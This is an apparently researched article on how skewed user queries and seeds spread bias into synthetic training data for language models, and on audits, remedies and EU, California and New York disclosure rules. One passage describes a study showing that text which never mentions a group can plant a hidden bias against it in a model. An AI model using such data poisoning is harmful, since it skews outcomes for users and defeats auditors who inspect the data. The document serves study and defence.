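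The researchers removed unsuitable questions by hand and put the remaining 400 or so to nine leading models of 2025. In one question, a company founder asks for an email proposing a fair division of shares. Grok 4 suggested 40% for a male founder, but an equal split of 33% each when the founder was a woman. More than 65% of the questions about sex produced a biased answer from at least one of the nine models. When the researchers replaced explicit labels with typical first names, the average bias score fell by about 40%. Testing with names could therefore make a model look fairer than it would be to users who state their group.

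The program selected questions for provoking bias, so the 65% doesn't estimate how often users meet it. The results also depend on the judge, although its ratings agreed fairly well with those of 47 people, and a second judge from another company gave similar scores. In a seed swap, the auditor should develop the questions on a separate model and then use the same ones for every version. Otherwise, the models used for the search would tend to look most biased. Staab and colleagues took the same precaution. The search cost about $150 for each attribute, and testing a further model cost about $8, so this is one of the cheaper parts of an audit.

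### Clean text does not guarantee a fair model

Auditors need to test the trained model even when the data contain nothing objectionable. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that a model can acquire a bias against a group from text that never mentions the group, so an auditor who searched that text for stereotypes would find none.

This was a deliberate demonstration. In the same experiments, ordinary synthetic data tended to reduce bias, and mathematics data had no meaningful effect. The finding shows that reading the data can't rule out a hidden bias, but it is no reason to assume that most synthetic datasets have one.

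Cho and colleagues also tested a statistical screen, which flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It missed more than a third of the biased datasets, and 12 neutral datasets are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 20%. Auditors also have to know which bias to look for. Even when a dataset passes, they still need to test the model trained on it.

### Tracing an answer back to its seeds

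If a test finds a biased answer, a developer will want to know which seeds caused it. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an answer. The developer could then look up each example's seeds in the record of its origin.

Attributing an answer to particular training examples is the hard part. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but doing this for each of a million examples would take too much computation. So most methods estimate the result, and the estimates can be poor. Khaddaj and colleagues used one method to predict how image classifiers would perform after training on different random subsets of the data. On a standard collection of photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was at most about 0.21. Part of the shortfall came from randomness in training,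 which no method can predict.

Some attribution tools don't estimate how removing training data would change a model's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one that instead retrieves the training passages most similar to the output, because the usual calculation was infeasible at that scale. These passages may be useful leads, but they didn't necessarily cause the output.

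Vo and colleagues searched the public instruction data of an Olmo 3 model for the sources of 1,590 answers that the model strongly favoured, and found a clear match for only a small fraction. When asked for a random big cat, the model most often chose the lion before instruction tuning (31% of attempts) and the tiger afterwards (87%). The data contain a request for a random big cat with the answer "Tiger", which is a plausible cause of the change. They also contain a request for a random butterfly with the answer "monarch", but the model had already chosen the monarch in 93% of attempts before tuning. Someone who looked only at the instruction data would find the two matches equally convincing. The researchers didn't retrain the model without the tiger example, which would have tested whether it caused the change.

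Other studies have included retraining. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained a model without the pairs their method flagged, and its accuracy rose by up to 4.5 percentage points. The results of the method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) closely matched those of retraining models from scratch. These results are encouraging, but neither study examined seed queries or a service gap.

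Researchers often test attribution on examples they have planted themselves. One test of *f-INE* (2025), a method that allows for chance differences between training runs, added 50 instructions with a negative slant on a public figure, such as Joe Biden, to a small clean dataset. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a search for deliberately false facts. These tests contain specific examples to find, whereas much of the problem with a skewed query log is what it lacks. If a model gives bad advice about Brazilian rental law because no seed mentioned the subject, attribution can't identify the missing request, since it can only rank examples that are in the data.

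Attribution is more promising for large blocks of data. A developer could estimate how much all the examples derived from the prompts of WildChat's heaviest users contributed to a service gap, then check the estimate by replacing those seed prompts, rerunning the pipeline and retraining the model.

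## What reduces propagation

A developer can reduce propagation when collecting queries, selecting seeds, generating requests or training the model. Acting at a later stage is usually cheaper, but it can't recover what people missing from the data would have asked. Suppose, as in the seed swap, that Portuguese speakers wrote 2% of the seeds but make up 10% of the reference population. The pipeline generates 100,000 requests from 10,000 seeds, 200 of them written by Portuguese speakers.

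### Recruiting the missing users

The most direct remedy is to collect more queries from Portuguese speakers. Adding 889 would bring their share to 10%. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled training example costs about $1.30, and Chitale and colleagues paid native speakers of Indian languages $2 for each item they rated. At those prices, the new queries would cost roughly $1,160 to $1,780. Recruiting speakers, explaining what they are agreeing to and removing personal details would cost extra.

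A developer could instead pay people for their existing chat histories. These contain questions people asked for their own reasons, whereas paid writers tend to copy the examples in their instructions. In the four-country ChatGPT study, each participant supplied 162 conversations on average, so six histories would be enough for 889 seeds. But those seeds would reflect the interests of only six people. With a limit of five seeds per person, the developer would need 178 people.

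Researchers who want to capture how people naturally speak often recruit speakers. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on making language technology work across cultures. It found that datasets about a culture's use of language relied especially on crowdsourced conversations. Methods for improving the systems themselves involved people much less often. More than 70 papers proposed a method that used prompting, but only 13 proposed one that kept people involved.

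### Using the existing seeds more often

If recruiting is too slow or expensive, the developer can weight each seed by its group's share of the reference population divided by the group's share of the seeds. Portuguese speakers make up 10% of the population but 2% of the seeds, so their weight is 10/2 = 5, and the weight for everyone else is 90/98 ≈ 0.92. A pipeline that would otherwise use every seed ten times then uses each Portuguese speaker's seed 50 times and each of the others about nine times.

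The table compares the options, assuming the generator's output keeps the same proportions as the seeds. The last column is the chance that the seeds contain no example of a topic that makes up one in 200 questions from Portuguese speakers.

| | Seeds from Portuguese speakers | Uses of each | Share of output | Chance of missing the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original seeds | 200 | 10 | 2% | 37% |
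| Reweighted seeds | 200 | 50 | 10% | 37% |
| 889 recruited queries added | 1,089 | 9 | 10% | 0.4% |

Reweighting corrects the Portuguese speakers' share without adding new topics, so many of the 10,000 requests written from those 200 seeds will resemble one another. A filter that removes near-copies could undo part of the correction. If it discards 30% of the Portuguese speakers' requests and 5% of the others, the Portuguese share falls from 10% to 7.6%.

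Banerjee and colleagues found similar repetition when they generated posts to train summarisation models. In preliminary experiments, reusing each post in many examples let a few posts dominate the data, so they used each post only once. A developer who reweights seeds can't follow that rule, but can limit how often the pipeline uses each seed and accept a share somewhat below 10%.

Survey researchers measure how much precision is lost to unequal weights with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example it is 10,000² / 13,265, or about 7,540. The 10,000 weighted seeds therefore estimate an overall average about as precisely as 7,540 equally weighted ones would. The effective sample size for Portuguese speakers alone is still 200.

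Developers can also match several traits at once. One method gives every combination, such as women in their thirties in Seoul, its own weight. Another, called raking, adjusts the weights to match the totals for one trait at a time and repeats until all the traits match. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, tried both on a million synthetic South Korean personas published by NVIDIA. The weights for combinations ranged from 0.87 to 1.24, within the 0.7 to 1.5 that South Korea's rules for election polls allow. A pollster who needed a weight of 5 would have to interview more people.

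Reweighting also requires knowing which group each seed came from, but query logs rarely reveal traits such as age or disability. Infinity Instruct favours rare skills, which requires no group labels but doesn't protect underrepresented users.

### Quotas and census-based personas

A developer can also specify the mix during generation by putting a region, occupation or age in each prompt, as in attributed prompting. Some pipelines use personas, short descriptions of imaginary people, for this purpose. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a collection of 743,010 personas from 177 countries and limits how many can share the same combination of demographic traits. This limit keeps common groups from dominating the data, but small groups also need a minimum number of personas.

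*NeMo Data Designer* explains that the mix of personas in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas follows census and administrative data, whereas earlier persona collections came from web pages. NVIDIA has used the US version to generate general chat and safety training examples.

The South Korean version shows how well this can work for basic traits. Song and Hong compared its mix of sex, age and province with official figures. The share of any group defined by these traits differed by at most 0.56 percentage points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals, and by at most 1.81 points from the resident register for April 2026, when NVIDIA released the personas. The personas included too few people aged 70 and over (15.2% against 16.3%), partly because the population had aged since the earlier statistics. Raking reduced the maximum error to 0.73 points.

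The fit is much worse for occupations. Bae (2026) notes in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* that NVIDIA's documentation describes sex, income, education and field of study as independent influences on occupation. In male-dominated types of work, women's share of the personas was two to three times the official figure. Whether the gap counts as a serious mismatch by Bae's threshold depends on how one sorts job titles into types of work.

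This error might be welcome in instruction data, since it weakens the link between men and certain jobs. Other missing links are harder to defend. For example, the share of personas in military service hardly varies with age, although South Korea conscripts young men. A developer who relied on these personas would probably get too few questions from conscripts, even if the personas included the right number of young men.

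### Do personas produce stereotypes?

Critics object that a model asked to speak for a group will caricature it. One version of this problem arises when the model also chooses who the person is. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe a person to match each set. The answers contained no information about race, yet GPT-4o made 99% of the people white.

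The researchers then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated in personality research with coldness and disregard for rules. The share of LGBTQ+ people among those GPT-4o generated rose from 30% to 94%. With GPT-3.5 it stayed below 1%, so the association depends on the model. These models are old, and another model had written the questionnaire answers. The experiment is a good reason to set demographic traits in advance, as quotas and census-based personas do, but it doesn't test what a model writes once those traits are fixed.

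*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested this by assigning demographic identities to five models and asking for self-descriptions. The descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic people contained more words distinguishing them from other groups, and they varied less in meaning. This supports the objection, because a developer could fill a quota for Hispanic users with thousands of requests that emphasise the same few things.

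*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that a demographic label can also move a model's judgments toward or away from the group's real judgments. It argues for comparing the full spread of answers within each group, since people in the same group disagree and an average hides this.

A persona is less likely to produce stereotypes when it gives only a person's circumstances. "You have two jobs and live in São Paulo" gives a model less to caricature than "write as a Brazilian". A developer can check for stereotypes by changing only the group label in a persona and generating again. If a Brazilian accountant asks about carnival and an otherwise identical Canadian accountant asks about tax, the model is relying too heavily on the label. This check can't show what Brazilian accountants ask, so the developer still needs some of their questions or local material for comparison.

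### Starting from local documents

Local documents can provide topics that a generator wouldn't produce on its own. *Neurograf v1* takes only the topics from local web pages, which makes the requests more local, but the answers may still be wrong about Romania. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) instead builds examples from web searches that match the task. All its search queries are in English, although the pages it finds can be in other languages.

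UPDESH, the Indian-language dataset described earlier, is the largest test of local documents here. About 7.3 million of its 9.5 million examples are reasoning exercises, mostly translated from English, and the rest are based on Wikipedia pages. Chitale and colleagues followed Wikipedia's categories on the culture of India and its states to collect 26,800 items on festivals, food, crafts, architecture and religious practice.

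An automatic filter removed text in the wrong language and text with too much repetition. It discarded less than 2% of most kinds of example, but 17% of the translations from English. Assamese lost the most because the model often wrote Bengali instead, which uses nearly the same script. A pipeline that starts with the same number of examples in each language can therefore end up with fewer in the smaller languages.

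Native speakers rated 2,000 examples in five of the languages on several qualities, each on a scale from 0 to 2. Only 27 of about 10,000 ratings were zero, which suggests that serious errors were rare. However, the raters did not judge whether people in their communities would ask such questions.

The researchers also tuned Llama and Phi-4 models on UPDESH and on three older datasets. The UPDESH version did best on 7 of 12 tests with Llama and 8 of 12 with Phi-4. It also had the best average translation scores for 16 languages absent from its training data, including Bhojpuri and Sanskrit.

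The next table shows what each part of the dataset contributed to the Llama model. Scores are out of 100, and the writing tests cover translation and summarising.

| Tuning data | Understanding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 12.7 |
| Translated exercises | 41.5 | 8.2 |
| Wikipedia-based examples | 48.5 | 19.7 |
| Both | 44.0 | 32.3 |

Used alone, Wikipedia-based examples worked better than translated exercises, but the model needed both to write well. Phi-4, however, gained little from adding the exercises. Local documents can therefore usefully supplement translated data but can't always replace it.

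On the practical questions from Indian communities, the standard UPDESH model received lower ratings than a model tuned on IndicAlign, an older dataset that combines translations, crowdsourced examples and synthetic conversations. Only a UPDESH model trained with shorter texts received higher ratings than the IndicAlign model. The tests also don't compare groups within a language, so they can't show whether rural users gained as much as urban ones.

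### Searching for culturally specific seeds

Chitale and colleagues relied on Wikipedia's own categories to find cultural subjects. *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for them automatically. A multilingual model turns the title and first paragraph of each Wikipedia article into an embedding. Articles on universal subjects such as mathematics tend to have embeddings close to those of their counterparts in other languages. Articles on subjects specific to one culture, such as *jianghu* (a Chinese term for a social world with its own moral code), tend to form separate clusters.

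The method kept clusters of at least five articles with more than 80% in one language. A Qwen model then wrote 50,000 instruction pairs from the selected articles. To test whether the choice of seed articles mattered, the researchers repeated the process with random Wikipedia articles. The table shows the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tests of cultural knowledge.

| Seeds for the extra training | CulturalBench-Hard | BLEnD |
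|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.6% | 82.6% |
| Random articles | 43.3% | 81.1% |
| Culturally specific articles | 47.0% | 85.8% |

This is good evidence that seeds matter, because the random articles made the model slightly worse on both tests. The method's lead over other ways of building cultural data is less certain. With a smaller Qwen model, the method beat the best competitor on CulturalBench-Hard by only 0.65 points, or eight questions out of 1,228.

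Searching a million articles cost about $11, whereas Zeng and colleagues estimate that choosing the seeds would cost $1,750 with GPT-4o and more than $50,000 with people. But the method uses language as a stand-in for culture. Ramadan has articles in dozens of languages, so the search might discard it as universal. The method also can't separate Kenyan from Tanzanian subjects if both appear in Swahili. Language experts rated its seeds as more culturally specific than those of an older method, but they only checked English, German, Japanese, Chinese, French and Spanish, not the languages with the fewest training examples.

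### Three repairs during training

A developer who already has a skewed dataset can try to limit its effect during training. Li and colleagues, whose synthetic biographies widened gaps between men and women, tested three ways to do this. The first puts a warning such as "The following text may contain bias" before each synthetic example. The second masks words that identify a group, replacing "Arabic" with a blank or "she" with "they". The third adds a penalty when real and synthetic examples have different average embeddings:

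penalty = (average embedding of real examples − average embedding of synthetic examples)²

| Repair | Where it helped most | Where it failed or did little |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Recognising women's professions; some salary recommendations | Hiring, unless only 5% of the data were synthetic; most stories about other cultures |
| Masking | Openly comparative text, when little of the data was synthetic | Salary recommendations when much of the data was synthetic; subtle cultural bias |
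| Penalty | Salary and hiring recommendations | Survey answers written in a cultural role; most stories about other cultures |

All three repairs reduced the loss of accuracy on women's biographies, but none worked reliably for every task and kind of bias. The warning could even draw attention to the contrast between men and women when the text compared them directly. With GPT-4o-mini, where the original bias had disadvantaged men, masking raised men's salaries and their share of hiring recommendations but didn't eliminate the gap.

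Each repair has a weakness. A warning works only if the model can recognise the bias. Masking removes information that some questions need, such as a patient's sex, and does not change dialect or choice of subject. The penalty compares averages, so a mix of very easy and very hard requests could look similar to a set of moderately hard ones. Li and colleagues conclude that for subtle biases in open-ended writing, developers also have to change how they generate the data.

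### What a fixed budget buys

The low price of synthetic data makes recruiting people hard to justify on average performance alone. In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal cost, using training examples with a preferred and a rejected answer. A human example cost an estimated $1.30 and a synthetic one about one or two cents, so $1,000 bought 769 human examples or at least 50,000 synthetic ones. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind and had another model compare the trained models' answers with reference answers.

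Synthetic data produced most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off. For general helpfulness, human data outperformed them only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. For summarising, human data never matched them. One human source, which inferred preferences from Reddit scores, left all three models worse at general helpfulness than before training.

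The study didn't measure differences between groups. All its data were in English, and its results are averages over 2,048 test questions per task. If Portuguese speakers had written 2% of those questions, raising the share of their questions that got good answers from 60% to 69%, as in the seed swap, would have changed the outcome of about four questions. A developer who looked only at the average would hardly notice the benefit of recruiting Portuguese speakers.

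The researchers also split a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data, and the mixtures nearly always did worse than the better source alone. But they didn't choose the human examples to fill gaps in the synthetic data. They suggest testing small amounts of targeted human data next. Adding the 889 recruited queries would be one such test, if someone scored the answers to Portuguese speakers separately.

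## Who can audit, and what the law requires

An auditor tracing how bias spreads through the pipeline needs material from every stage, but most of it stays inside the company that built the model. Outsiders see only what the developer chooses to publish or what the law requires it to disclose. As of December 2026, the EU and California require public summaries of training data, and New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

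### Three levels of access

Suppose Portuguese should make up 10% of requests, but a dataset of 100,000 contains only 1,000 in Portuguese. An auditor with only the dataset can measure the 1% share but can't explain it. With the query log and the selected seeds, she could check whether the share was already low before generation. The metadata would show whether the generator received any sign of the seeds' language, and the generator's prompt might contain an instruction to write in English. She also needs the filter's rules and the requests it discarded, since the filter may have removed Portuguese requests.

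A public dataset comes closest to allowing a full audit when its developers also publish the recipe they used to generate it. If the seeds came from WildChat, an auditor can look up the original log, and if the generator has open weights, she can rerun the pipeline with different seeds. She can do neither if the seeds are private and the generator is a withdrawn commercial model. Even a careful datasheet can't replace the requests that developers discarded, which they have little reason to keep.

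A published summary describes the kinds of data in general terms and gives an auditor nothing to count.

An auditor with access only to the model can ask paired questions to find out whether some users get worse answers. She can't tell whether the seeds are responsible by comparing the company's old model with its new one, because the company will have changed many other things too. If the weights are open, she could also give the model an empty chat template, as Xu and colleagues did, and read the requests it writes. She might learn something about the tuning data from these requests, but pretraining and reinforcement learning influence them too, so they aren't a sample of the query log.

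| Question | Public dataset | Published summary | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use both real queries and synthetic data? | Yes, if the recipe is public | Usually | No |
| What share of the final data does a group have? | Yes, within the limits of labelling | No | No |
| At which stage did the share fall? | Only with the log, the seeds and the discarded requests | No | No |
| Did the seeds cause the fall? | Only by rerunning the pipeline | No | No |
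| Do some users get worse answers? | Only by training a model on it | No | Yes |

The developer's own staff can answer all five questions, as could an outside auditor or regulator with the same access.

### The EU's duty to look for bias

Of the AI systems it allows, the EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" ones most heavily. These include systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Companies that provide high-risk systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring companies to check whether bias in user queries has carried into synthetic data.

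The European Union's rules for high-risk AI don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit were due on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules now start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market have a grace period, which ends if the provider significantly changes the design.

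Even then, the duty may not cover the instruction data used to train a chatbot. Suppose a company builds a CV-screening tool on another company's general-purpose model. The tool's builder provides the high-risk system, but it may never have seen the seeds or the synthetic instructions that went into the model. It could test whether the tool treats applicants differently and still be unable to find out why.

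### Sensitive data for bias tests

The same regulation made it easier for developers to check for bias voluntarily. EU law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. *Article 4a*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, lists these categories, which include ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not age, sex or language. Previously, the AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new article extends this permission to companies that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

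A chatbot company could therefore label some queries by the user's ethnicity to measure a skew. Labelling queries by language doesn't require this permission, and dialect is a borderline case because it can reveal ethnicity. The regulation specifically mentions biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which includes loops where badly served users are missing from the next log.

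The company may use sensitive data only if it can show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It might first have to try a workaround, such as the artificial customer records that Ramineni and colleagues built from census data. It also has to control access to the sensitive data, record why it needed it, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended.

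The condition that no "other parties" may receive or access the data is a serious obstacle to outside audits. On a plain reading, the company couldn't give its labelled queries to university researchers, although it could publish the totals. It is less clear whether a contractor working under the company's instructions counts as another party. The condition protects users, but it also means few people could check the labels for mistakes. For general chatbots, auditing for bias is optional, because under the article the wider permission creates no obligation to look for it.

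### What the EU's public summary asks

Companies that provide general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, must also publish a summary of the data used in every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes the form they fill in. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

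One purpose of the summary is to help other companies assess the diversity of the data, so that they can guard against discrimination and respect different languages and cultures, but the form is poorly suited to this. Developers describe the languages covered, with a focus on the EU's official ones, but don't have to give their shares. A developer could list Portuguese whether it made up 1% of the data or 10%. Developers must provide demographic details only where they are readily available, relevant and practicable to report. They can give even the total amount of text as a range, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

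On the form, a company must state whether it trained the model on users' interactions with that model or on data from its other products, and which products those were. It must also state whether it created synthetic data and which models wrote it. The form has no question about seeds. A developer that extracted metadata from users' queries, and trained only on new requests written from that metadata, could argue that it hadn't trained on user data and answer no. The section on synthetic data also excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, and gives AI-written metadata as an example. The developer would still have to report the synthetic requests, but perhaps not the metadata extraction that connects them to real people.

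A public query log can be just as hard to spot. Developers have to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of the public data they used of that type, such as text. For a developer who used 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens. WildChat's first release has roughly a million conversations, which would have to average 150,000 tokens each to reach that threshold. Developers can include the log in a general description of their smaller datasets without naming it, even if it supplied the seeds for most of their instructions.

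The Commission left out the exact mix of data to protect trade secrets. That is a reasonable concern, but the 3% rule works badly for instruction tuning because a small dataset can have a large effect on how a model behaves.

### California's definition mentions seeds

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence uses. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data that share some of the seeds' statistical characteristics. This definition comes close to describing how bias in seed data carries into synthetic data.

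But the law's only requirement about synthetic data generation is that developers disclose whether they used it. They may choose to explain its purpose, and they don't have to disclose what the seeds were or which characteristics the seeds passed on. The definition may not cover methods without seeds, such as Xu and colleagues' empty template.

| What the developer must report | EU template | California |
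|---|---|---|
| Sources of the data | Varies by type of source | Sources or owners, in a high-level summary |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no | Yes or no |
| Model that wrote them | Name or description | Not required |
| Seeds they came from | Not required | Not specifically |
| Languages | General description | Not required |
| Cleaning and other processing | Mainly measures on copyright and illegal content | Whether there was any, and its purpose |

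California's wording is broader in one respect, because the law requires a "high-level" summary of the datasets used in the system's "development". A query log used only for seeds seems to fit that description, so a developer would have less excuse to omit it. However, Parker points out in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law doesn't define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism.

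The courts could also still strike down the law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement while the case proceeds, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains that the judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and didn't rule that the law is constitutional. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that an appeals court heard xAI's arguments on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later.

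### What developers' summaries reveal

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long. It lists information from users among the company's sources, and the next sentence reads "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The summary doesn't state whether the two are related, so OpenAI's models might have written the synthetic data from users' queries, from web pages or without any source text. In *Privacy designed with intelligence*, OpenAI says it increasingly uses its own models to generate training data for future ones, and presents this as a way to protect privacy. If those models start from users' queries, the synthetic data could improve privacy and still carry the skew in the queries.

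The summary also mentions that users can opt out of having their content used for training. This could skew the data if people who write about their health or immigration status opt out more often than people who write about code. OpenAI doesn't report how many users opt out or what they use ChatGPT for.

Anthropic's summary is longer but has similar gaps. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that it lists "opted-in user contributions" and "internal generation" among its continuing sources. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* states more clearly that the company uses both data from its own products and synthetic data. Johnston considers Anthropic's disclosure perhaps the best among its peers, yet too vague to satisfy the law. For example, it gives the amount of data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had already trained Llama 3 on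 15 trillion in 2024. A summary this vague about the total probably won't provide much information about a small language's share.

QuillBot, a smaller company that makes writing software, says slightly more. Its *How was your training data acquired?* explains that its specialists annotate user data and that its own and other companies' models generated synthetic data. It too lists user data and synthetic data separately, so a reader can't tell whether the annotated user data served as seeds for the synthetic data.

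### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit and to tell applicants about the tools. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of algorithms.

An audit of a hiring tool can reveal unequal outcomes without access to the training data. Suppose a tool recommends 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. The women's rate is three quarters of the men's, which is a reason to investigate. But the gap could come from the model's instruction data, its pretraining, the employer's scoring rules or differences between the applicants, so these figures alone can't be used to tell whether the seeds were balanced.

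The law's record also suggests that relying on companies to come forward is risky. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller published an audit in December 2025 that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city had found one. A review of 32 companies can't show how common violations are across the city, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the city was missing most potential violations.

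The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post their audits, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer who ignored the law could therefore be harder to catch than one who published a poor audit. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) also lists inadequate reviews of bias audits among the state's findings. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

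### Would any of these rules reveal propagation?

None of the EU, California or New York rules would reveal to the public that bias in user queries had carried into synthetic data. The training data summaries required by the EU and California can show that a developer used both user data and synthetic data, but not that one came from the other. If the queries served only as seeds, the EU summary might not even show that the developer used both. New York's audits can find a gap in hiring recommendations, but they don't trace it to training data.

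Regulators may be able to see more. The European Union's regulation provides for the AI Office to request information and carry out inspections when it supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model from the same company. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documentation through the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Either route could in principle give access to the seeds, prompts and discarded requests. But the documents won't include a group's share at each stage if the developer never measured it, and the discarded requests may no longer exist.

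A small addition to the public summaries would let outsiders see at which stage a language's share fell. For each large synthetic dataset, developers could name the source of the seeds and give the rounded shares of the main languages in the log, the seeds and the final data. Companies might object that this reveals where their users are, but several already publish figures on use by country, and it would reveal little about their prompts or filters.

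Those shares still wouldn't show whether different seeds would have produced a better result. The developer would have to run a seed swap, or let an auditor run one, to find that out. The developer could publish the results without releasing private queries, though New York's experience suggests a regulator should check that the test took place and was done properly.
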